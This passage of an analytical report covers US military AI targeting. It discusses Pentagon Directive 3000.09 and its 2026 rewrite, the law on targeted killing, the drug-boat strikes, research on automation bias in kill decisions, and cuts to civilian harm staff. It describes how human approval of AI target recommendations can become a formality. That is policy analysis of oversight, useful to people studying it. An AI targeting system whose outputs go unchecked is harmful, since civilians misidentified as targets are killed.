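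The target-development software apparently contained warnings, and commanders went ahead anyway. They might also have gone ahead despite another alert. A stronger safeguard would keep a target off the strike list until someone had looked at a recent image and recorded what it showed. That would take more time, and the commanders reportedly wanted to save time.

Lewis is also cautious because, in his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. Armed forces have apparently done little to try such features, so it is unclear how well they would work.

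Militaries can use the hours that software saves to check each target or to add more targets. Feldstein argues that they now use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and the numbers from Iran are consistent with that. A special operations unit that follows one person for weeks has less reason to do that. Unless its commanders assign it more targets, it could use the saved time to watch that person's house longer and learn who else sleeps there.

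## The rules on human approval and targeted killing

No American law sets a minimum time for checking a target before a strike. The main rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that the defense secretary can change without asking Congress. It covers how the military develops and uses weapons with some autonomy. A strike that complies with the directive can still be illegal, because the law of armed conflict, human rights law and American domestic law determine whom the United States may kill. Those laws apply equally to a sniper, a crewed aircraft and a drone that finds its own target.

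### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An operator selects the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, but the software may do nearly everything else, including finding possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and steering the missile. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", the directive's term for having a human on the loop.

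The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can choose a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of picking each target individually. A type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, is too broad. A loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after a convoy already on the screen, but autonomous if it searches a valley for armored vehicles.

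This line can become unclear during an attack. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after spotting it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The same problem would arise in a targeted killing if a drone were following four men in a car and they got out and walked into a market.

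The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Tan, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the military uses a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the wording in the 2023 version without clarifying it. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a sailor facing an incoming missile has less time to deliberate than an officer planning a raid. But the vagueness makes it very hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a particular strike broke the rule.

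The directive does not require a human in the loop for every attack. That phrase does not appear in its policy or definitions, and much of the text covers how to get approval for weapons that attack without a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. If it stays within those limits, all of the human judgment can come before launch. The directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, but the legal publication Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, even inside the Pentagon, that it bans some of them.

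### The senior review

That scrutiny consists of two reviews, one before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and one before the military fields it. Three senior officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the design accounts for risks to bystanders, that tests were realistic, that operators have proper training and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

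Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, vehicles or vessels against equipment such as missiles and drones | The weapon | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | The weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes |

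The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment. A machine that selected and killed people by itself would therefore need the review, even if an operator were watching. But the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define.

It also leaves out much of what the center might do. The rules on fielding do not apply to tests, exercises and experiments, and formal development begins only after a weapon's early technical work, so the center could probably test an autonomous prototype without senior review. Targeting software would not need that review either, as long as an operator still chose the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close part of this gap.

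SOCOM's commander has the same duties under the directive as the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, including testing weapons, certifying that operators know how to use them and arranging legal reviews. A center for training and testing could take on much of this work. The CIA has none of these duties because the directive covers only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. The same targeting software could therefore fall under different rules depending on which agency flew the drone.

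There is little evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Asked again after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Tan knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also knew of no official statement denying it.

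### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. The pressure to change it came from a dispute over which uses of their models AI companies could forbid. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that vendors must let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon retaliated.

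On June 5, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for contracts that prevent any company from disabling an AI system the military depends on. The memorandum calls for accountability through the chain of command but mentions human oversight only once, to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it.

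It is unclear whether Hegseth issued the update. The Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. A new version could keep the human-judgment standard but widen the exemptions, which would matter more for the center than a change in the general wording.

Sen. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or faulty targeting recommendations, from killing American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, and that an enemy might cause one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon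 was still saying little about which weapons go through review.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the human-judgment standard and the senior review into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer drop them by memo. Its draft NDAA would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the system keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon maintain a database of failures and near misses. According to Liang, the draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version would mostly have the Pentagon consider these issues when it updates the directive. The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by early December.

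### When a targeted killing is lawful

Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill someone only when that is strictly necessary to protect life. A fight with a non-state group becomes an armed conflict when the group is organized enough to wage one and the violence is more intense than riots or ordinary crime. The state may then attack the group's fighters because they are fighters, even when they are asleep.

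The rule of distinction requires a military to tell enemy fighters apart from civilians, who are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon and calling off the strike if the situation changes. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in detail, but it accepts their core as binding.

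Software could help with the precautions, and perhaps with recognizing a face, but establishing that a man belongs on the target list is much harder. *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (White and Schogol, 2026) cites a Los Angeles Times report on a 62-year-old in Lebanon whom Israel tracked with AI. He had once fought for Hezbollah but by then had an administrative role rebuilding a village. Human operators oversaw the drone strike that killed him outside his family's home. If he had stopped fighting, he was probably a civilian, no matter how accurate the tracking was or how carefully the operators watched.

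Proportionality is hard to judge with autonomous weapons because the facts can change after launch. A commander may correctly judge that a road is empty, and a bus may arrive 20 minutes later. The directive's limits on time and area help because a shorter search leaves less time for the commander's estimate to go out of date, but not if the estimate was wrong from the start.

The American ban on assassination restricts targeted killing less than its name suggests. President Gerald Ford introduced it in 1976, after a Senate investigation exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. The current version is part of Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. The order forbids government employees to take part in assassination but does not define the word. Government lawyers have long argued that it does not cover killing an enemy in wartime or in lawful self-defense.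 On that reading, whether the ban applies to a killing depends on the same questions as the rest of the law. A president can also amend or revoke the order.

The government also needs legal authority for each campaign. For most targeted killings since 2001, it has relied on the law that Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks, which allowed force against those responsible and anyone who had harbored them. Successive administrations stretched this law to cover groups that did not exist in 2001, such as the Islamic State. Presidents also claim power under the Constitution to defend the country without asking Congress first. Under international law, the government usually cites self-defense or the consent of the government where the strike takes place.

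Whether a killing can be justified as self-defense depends on how imminent an attack must be. A Justice Department paper leaked in 2013, on killing American citizens who lead al-Qaeda, did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Its defenders argue that terrorists plan in secret and the chance to stop them may not come again. But under this standard a person can remain an imminent threat for years, which makes it easy to keep a name on a list until software finds a match.

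### The strikes on alleged drug boats

The boat strikes test the limits of that authority. On September 2, 2025, American forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom Trump described as members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Frank Bradley, now SOCOM's commander, ran the operation as head of JSOC. The campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year.

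The administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organizations. It called the people on the boats "unlawful combatants", whom the military could kill without trying to arrest them. The Guardian reported in November that the government had also argued internally that cocaine pays for cartel violence against the security forces of allies such as Mexico. Under that argument, the drugs would be the military target, and the deaths of any civilians on board would be collateral damage. Officials also point to the large number of Americans who die of overdoses each year.

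Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, said the strikes violated human rights law, and many legal scholars agree. They argue that smuggling is a crime and that the people on the boats are civilians whom the Coast Guard could stop and arrest, as it has for decades. Designating a group as terrorist lets the government freeze its money and prosecute its supporters, but does not authorize killing its members. Congress has not authorized force against the cartels either.

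The critics have the stronger case. The cartels were not fighting American forces when the campaign began, although they are violent and some are well organized, and selling drugs is not an armed attack in the usual legal sense. The overdose argument is also factually weak, because most overdose deaths involve fentanyl, which comes mainly overland from Mexico, while the boats typically carry cocaine. If a cargo became a military target because it financed violence, a state could bomb almost any criminal business.

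In the first attack, two men survived the initial missile and were clinging to the wreck when Bradley ordered another strike, which killed them. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal one. Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that the wreck still held cocaine and that the men might have been able to continue their trip. Some Republicans who saw the video accepted this explanation, while several Democrats found the video very disturbing. Even if the government were right about the armed conflict, the second strike would be hard to defend unless the men were still fighting or trying to escape.

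Senior officials approved these attacks, and nobody has suggested that a machine chose the boats. Human approval therefore did not resolve the dispute. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said after a briefing that officials did not think they needed to identify the people on board before attacking. Selecting boats by their route, speed and apparent cargo would be easier to automate than finding a named person. Southern Command has been setting up SAWC in the same region. Software trained on past strikes would also learn any legal mistakes made in them.

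Autonomy could also weaken Congress's control over such campaigns. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorized "hostilities" after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The Justice Department told lawmakers that the boat strikes did not count as hostilities, partly because the people on the boats could not endanger American troops. If that argument is right, a president could fight indefinitely without Congress's approval by using machines that keep Americans out of range.

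### What commanders have promised

Bradley's exchange with Rep. Jason Crow was on March 18, 2026, five weeks before Klippenstein's article, so Bradley wasn't responding to questions about the center. According to Small Wars Journal's *US House Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2026), he had just described "abundant lethal autonomy" as both a threat and something his forces could use. He assured Crow that "there is always a human in the kill chain" but did not specify what the human decides.

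He went somewhat further on May 19 at SOF Week, an annual special operations conference in Tampa. "There will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence," he said, as White and Schogol reported. He also said that SOCOM does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions, which, taken literally, would rule out autonomous weapons. But Bradley compared the person using AI to someone who throws a stone from a sling and must trust it to hit the intended target. That comparison could also cover an operator who launches a munition to search for targets, because the operator has decided to use violence and trusts the machine to deliver it correctly.

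Adm. Brad Cooper's promise during the war with Iran was more precise because it covered what not to shoot and when to shoot, as well as the choice of targets. It leaves little room for a weapon that finds its own target after launch, but Cooper was speaking about operations in the Middle East and could not bind SOCOM or future commanders. All of these are statements of intent, so an officer who broke one would not necessarily violate the directive, and Hegseth could permit more autonomy without asking either admiral to retract a statement.

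### Whether approval becomes a formality

A promise of human approval may lose its effect over time, even if it is sincere. Klippenstein describes a pattern in which the military adopts a technology with a human safeguard, the safeguard slows operations, and approval becomes a formality. He says this happened with Air Force drones but gives no figures.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group on AI policy, made a similar argument in April 2026 with more evidence. It cited two accidents with Patriot air defense missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the operator had less than ten seconds to intervene. The Army then told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take an extra step before firing. In the second, an officer ordered launchers back to ready status as a precaution,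 and the system automatically fired at an American plane. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

These accidents are more relevant to a ship's defenses than to most targeted killings, because Patriot crews may have only seconds before a missile arrives, while a team hunting a militant leader may have days. But laboratory experiments suggest that people defer too much to machines even without such extreme time pressure, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

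In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65 percent of the time, even though they knew the gauges were completely reliable.

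Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to targeted killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images unmarked, and had to remember which kind it was and decide whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The researchers had urged them to take the task seriously and shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The effect may be smaller in a real operations room, because an analyst with a clear photograph would probably be harder to sway than someone relying on a half-remembered image.

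Training might help, but it might not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those with the most knowledge. A short course could therefore make operators more confident in a program without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

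ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defense and a waiver for commanders. It bases this partly on research showing that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds and gain less from extra time after about seven. In one study it cites, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the cars were and how fast they were moving. Participants' placement of the cars improved little after seven to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20.

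Five seconds might be enough to notice that a missile is about to hit a friendly plane, but it is far too short to discover that a building on a target list has become a school, as in Minab, or that a man has left a militant group. ARI accepts that the delay would only be a minimum, and also wants better training and independent certification of AI systems before the military buys them. For planned strikes, a better test of the review would be how often people reject the software's proposals. The Pentagon could add known false targets to the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers approve. It does not appear to have published such figures.

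### The case for allowing more autonomy

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that much of this debate is decades late. ARI itself lists weapons that can already attack without a person approving each shot, including the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system, the Patriot, and Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) warns against "chasing phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding the technology, and notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers quite mundane systems.

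The older systems show that autonomy in weapons is not new, but they give little support to autonomous manhunts. They mostly look for distinctive signals, such as a radar's emissions or an object flying fast toward a ship, while a militant in a city may look and move just like his neighbors. Engineers can also trace the fixed rules that the older systems follow. Modern AI learns its rules from examples, so it can fail in ways that are hard to predict when conditions change.

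Supporters also argue that America's enemies will not wait to build autonomous weapons. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were developing weapons that would fire automatically when a sensor detected movement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior American leaders think the United States might have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This argument is strong for a war with China, where speed matters and jamming could make a drone useless if it needs constant contact with its operator. It is much weaker for a strike on a militant in a country where American drones can circle for hours with a working video link.

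In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) offers a more practical reply, arguing that the debate focuses too much on the moment after a weapon's launch. People design the weapon, assign its mission and decide when and where to activate it, so he considers a human always to be in the loop. He thinks the Pentagon lacks clear guidance for the commander making those choices, because Directive 3000.09 is mostly about development.

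He proposes that only people with special training should plan such missions, and that commanders should complete a checklist before launch. The military could restrict these weapons to certain types of target and situations, and planners would set further limits for each mission. After an accident, investigators would determine what went wrong and share the lessons with everyone who builds or uses the weapon. He also warns against keeping launch authority at unnecessarily high levels, because that could make the weapons too slow to use.

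Limits of this kind would make many missions safer. A munition that may attack only radars, within a ten-mile box at sea and for half an hour, has few chances to kill a civilian. The limits work less well when the target is a person, because a camera cannot see that someone is a militant leader. A planner would have to define the target by a face, a phone or a pattern of behavior, any of which can point to the wrong person.

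Deveraux's argument also shows how little Bradley committed to in his assurance to Crow. If designing and launching a weapon counts as being in the loop, every weapon, including a land mine, has a human in its kill chain. Bradley's assurance would be more useful if he specified the last point at which a person looks at the actual target and can still stop the attack.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have been discussing common rules on these weapons since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Tan attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

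On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The decision does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a text, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Negotiators also have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much control a person must keep. If they adopt a definition like the Pentagon's, the rules would cover a munition that selects its own targets but probably not software that proposes a name for an officer to approve.

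## How civilian harm is prevented and recorded, and what was cut

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians. In practice, this depends on people who find out who lives near a target and check after an attack whether any of them died. The Pentagon calls this work civilian harm mitigation and response. It began building a large program to do this work in 2022 and dismantled most of the program in 2025, the year before Klippenstein reported on the Special Operations Autonomous Warfare Center.

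### Before, during and after a strike

Targeting maps mostly show what the military wants to hit, so before a strike, specialists show commanders the civilians and places to avoid, such as families sheltering in an empty factory, a clinic or a bus route. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy called for mapping civilians in real time and analyzing the risks to them in depth, as Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

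Specialists also advise on the target itself, and some act as a red team that argues against the plan. If officers think a man is carrying a rocket on his shoulder because they see a long object there, the red team asks what else the object could be and what evidence would settle it. Before the Minab strike, a red team could have asked when anyone had last looked at the building.

In the last minutes before an attack, someone has to confirm that the object on the screen is the intended target (the military calls this positive identification) and stop the attack if civilians come too close. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff, which supports the military's top officer, had not set a standard for how certain that person must be. The Joint Staff replied that the 2022 plan had not asked it to. The lack of a standard matters more with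 AI. If a program gives an 85 percent chance that a truck is a launcher, each command has to decide for itself whether that is enough.

After a strike, a command collects reports of harm from its own forces, journalists, relatives and groups such as Airwars, a British organization that tracks civilian casualties. A small assessment team compares each report with strike records and video to judge whether it is credible. Serious cases may go to a formal investigation. The military can then acknowledge the harm, pay the family and tell the people planning the next strike what went wrong.

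This process can fail at the first step. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send its evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). By then the center had nine people, and officials said their superiors were keeping them from investigating major incidents.

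### The 2022 plan and the two laws

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis started the first version of the program during Trump's first term, after The New York Times reported in 2017 on civilians killed by airstrikes in Iraq. Lloyd Austin, defense secretary under President Biden, expanded it in 2022, after the newspaper uncovered more failures, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Austin's action plan, which the Pentagon released in August 2022, had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The actions were scheduled through the end of September 2025, with more than half due in 2023. The objectives included better information about civilians in targeting, fewer mistaken identifications and a common way of recording harm. The plan also required combatant commands to have their own teams, with people to assess reports of harm and study where civilians live, according to Just Security, a legal publication.

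A defense secretary can drop an action plan, but the law requires two parts of the program. In 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. The policy must give the public a way to report harm and ensure that commands share lessons. A law passed in 2022 requires the defense secretary to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

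However, the plan and the laws are hard to separate. The Pentagon issued the legally required policy in December 2023 and specified in it that the military would carry it out through the action plan. Abandoning the plan therefore left the policy without many of the people and tools it relied on.

The Army set up the Center of Excellence near the Pentagon in 2023. It had about 40 people at the start of 2025 and a yearly budget of $7 million. Its staff advised commands, studied past mistakes and taught a basic course to 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government. A defense official told The Intercept that the office was just "hitting its stride" in late 2024.

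### What the inspectors found

According to the inspector general's May 2026 report, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. An appendix to the report instead lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. The label "mostly complete" is generous, because an action could qualify if most of the organizations responsible for it were merely on track.

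Still, the DoD Inspector General found substantial progress. The Joint Staff had revised eight manuals, including the one on targeting. Five of the ten combatant commands it examined had drafted their own policies. The Army had reopened a school for red teams. Most commands had named people to assess reports of harm, although few had practiced doing it.

The program also had problems before Hegseth took office. At least 14 organizations had trouble hiring qualified people. The senior committee in charge did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, when only nine months of the schedule remained. Some of the work would probably have been late under any defense secretary.

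In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army each proposed that Hegseth eliminate or drastically shrink the Center of Excellence. The Army also wanted to end the action plan and the policy. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center of Excellence, and in June it sent Congress a budget that cut the program's money for 2026.

Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but much of the program had stopped long before then. The senior committee did not meet after December 2024. The Army ended funding for red team instructors, and commands moved their specialists to other jobs. One official told the inspectors that it made little sense to spend resources on a program that might soon change. At the end of September 2025, none of the 11 objectives was complete, though the Joint Staff said one was. This does not show that all 133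 actions were incomplete, although some news coverage suggested they were.

The Army also stopped paying for a database meant to hold reports, assessments, investigations and payments from every command in the same format. The inspectors' summary says the database was on track for its first use in October 2025, but their appendix says testers found it unusable, so it might have arrived late or needed expensive repairs. But nothing replaced it, and the Center of Excellence needed it for three of the nine purposes Congress had given the center.

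The consequences were visible on the day the report came out, when Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, asked Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about reports that 22 schools and several hospitals had been hit in Iran. "There's no way we can corroborate that," he replied, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents, although some may have been Israeli strikes.

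Even with a database, answering Gillibrand's question would have required people to check the reports and enter the results. According to Cooper, Central Command had one person left for this work, down from ten. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, also reports that one person was left, but puts the original team at 16. The original figures may differ because the sources used different dates or counted part-time staff differently.

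Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the inspectors' call for a plan to comply with the two laws. He argued that the Pentagon already complied because it had appointed the required official and the Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General answered that the official must also make sure the policy works, and that Congress gave the center specific tasks. Under Colby's reading, the Pentagon could satisfy the law by appointing an official and keeping a few staff at the center, even if the policy failed and the center's tasks went undone. The inspectors have the better argument, although they wrote only that the department "may not comply".

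### The commanders' advice and the reasons for the cuts

The commanders who would lose the specialists had advised against most of the cuts. In early 2025, Hegseth asked them to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington and ending the program. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which carries ProPublica's investigation, reports that nine chose the 65 percent cut. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole program.

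Hegseth gave the commanders no option without cuts, so the nine answers don't show that anyone wanted to lose 65 percent of the staff. There were 11 combatant commands at the time. If those commands were the 11 that answered, SOCOM's commander, Bradley's predecessor, was among the nine who wanted to keep the program running.

Central Command defended its team on military grounds. In one memo, its leaders warned that cuts would make American attacks less efficient by increasing "target misidentification", since a strike on the wrong building leaves the intended target intact. In another, they wrote that the specialists had made the command more precise and therefore "more lethal". Commands usually defend their own staff, but that is a weaker explanation for a team of only 16 people.

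Hegseth saw the program as "woke" and a distraction from "maximum lethality", according to current and former officials. He later told generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary called the program redundant. Military lawyers and intelligence officers already have to consider civilians, and a separate staff can duplicate their work. That argument is most convincing for commands that rarely carry out strikes, and much less so for Central Command, where the existing lawyers and analysts did not catch the error at Minab.

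Other senior officers had praised the work before the Iran war. Before he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Gen. Dan Caine told senators that the commands saw benefits from the program. Cooper spoke of his "passion" for the issue when he was nominated to lead Central Command. Hunke, who manages the U.S. program at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, collected both statements.

The number of deaths caused by the cuts is harder to determine. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes the strikes on alleged drug boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in that year's campaign in Yemen alone. But the United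 States was also bombing more than before, which would have raised the toll even with a full staff.

Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Center of Excellence until 2025, called the inspectors' report a "whitewash" and said they had ignored a deliberate attempt to shut the program down immediately. He also told The Intercept that 90 percent of the positions were gone. ProPublica's figures support that claim, showing that the program shrank from a little under 200 people to around two dozen.

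The charge of a whitewash is partly unfair, because the inspectors did describe the proposals to eliminate the program and the request to repeal the law. But they listed these alongside slow hiring and poor guidance, so a quick reader could think the program had mostly just fallen behind. Bryant says he lost his job after exposing the cuts, so he has reason to be angry with the Pentagon, but he also has firsthand knowledge of what happened.

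### Whether the program came back

The Pentagon seems to have begun reconsidering the cuts in the spring of 2026. In April, Colby sent Hegseth a proposal to restart the program with 70 full-time people, about 35 percent of the old staff. This was roughly what nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Regional commands would rebuild their teams, and the Center of Excellence would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, where it might work more easily with the Navy and Air Force. Defense One reported in August that the commanders supported the plan and that a partial revival could come soon.

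In July, officials said the Center of Excellence still had nine people. Allam and Rose reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026) that members of an international group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in Belgium in September without an American delegation, although the United States had helped found the group. By early December, there was no public sign that Hegseth had approved the proposal to restore the program, so it appears to have survived in a much reduced form. Colby's office was due to finish a review of the underlying policy by the end of December.

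Meanwhile, the remaining staff turned to software. According to an unreleased annual report that The Intercept obtained, they built an AI assistant that helps officers analyze information about civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise, it cut assessment time by 97 percent, so a ten-hour job would take 18 minutes. They also used Maven to develop a tool that shows commands more fully where civilians are.

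This is the most promising use of AI in the program, because analysts preparing a thousand targets don't have ten hours for each. But the 97 percent figure measures speed, and the published account doesn't report how many schools or crowded houses the assistant missed. A specialist with direct access to the commander also has a better chance of getting a strike delayed than the assistant, which can't make a commander wait, and most of those specialists have left.

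### The claim about the 2027 budget

Klippenstein writes that the 2027 request "zeroes out" money for civilian harm mitigation but, as with the center's name, he cites no document or page. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit O-1* (2026), which lists running costs, including SOCOM's eight lines, is too broad to confirm or refute this. It lists about $383 billion in discretionary requests. Before the cuts, the whole civilian harm program cost around $80 million a year, about 0.02% of that sum, spread across many commands.

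The Department of War publishes separate sets of detailed justification books for the Army, Navy, Air Force and defense-wide organizations. The Army's could show whether the Center of Excellence is funded, and the others could show whether the commands still have money for their own specialists.

The claim is plausible, because the 2026 request had already removed most of the money for dedicated positions, and the 2027 request may continue that cut. Funding of exactly zero is less likely, because the law still requires the Center of Excellence and someone was paying its nine employees in July. The Pentagon could pay them from a general Army account without listing the program. Colby's proposal for 70 people dates from April, the month the request went to Congress, so it probably came too late to affect the budget books.

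Klippenstein may therefore be right that the request has no dedicated money for this work, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it. If he is, Congress could still add the money back. Restoring the entire program would cost about $80 million, less than 0.2 percent of what the Pentagon requested for DAWG.

### Verity Coyle's appeal

On April 29, 2026, Hegseth told a House committee about a planned sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, DefenseScoop reported. Later that day, Verity Coyle, deputy director of the crisis, conflict and arms division at Human Rights Watch, responded to the plan and to his talk of lethality by calling for civilian protection. Her comments appeared in the Common Dreams article *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, which doesn't mention SOCOM's center.

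Coyle wanted the United States to give up its "sole focus on achieving maximum lethality". She asked for safeguards so that the military distinguishes civilians from fighters and judges whether the expected harm is proportionate. She also urged governments to support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to regulate military AI more broadly. She offered principles more than procedures, and did not say, for example, how long an officer should spend checking a target or who should be able to stop a strike.

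Coyle's case for a treaty does not depend on American support. She argued that the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions had created norms that major powers eventually followed, even though they had not wanted them. The record is mixed, since the United States never joined either treaty and sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Inspectors can also find landmines and cluster munitions in a warehouse, whereas an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and a software update could turn one into the other.

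In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) raised a problem closer to SOCOM's likely work, warning that protection could weaken gradually if states let a program's probabilities replace legal judgment. A program might calculate a 90 percent chance that a phone belongs to a militant, but that would not establish whether the person holding it is a lawful target. In November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) again pressed governments to act, shortly before they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules.

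### What other groups want

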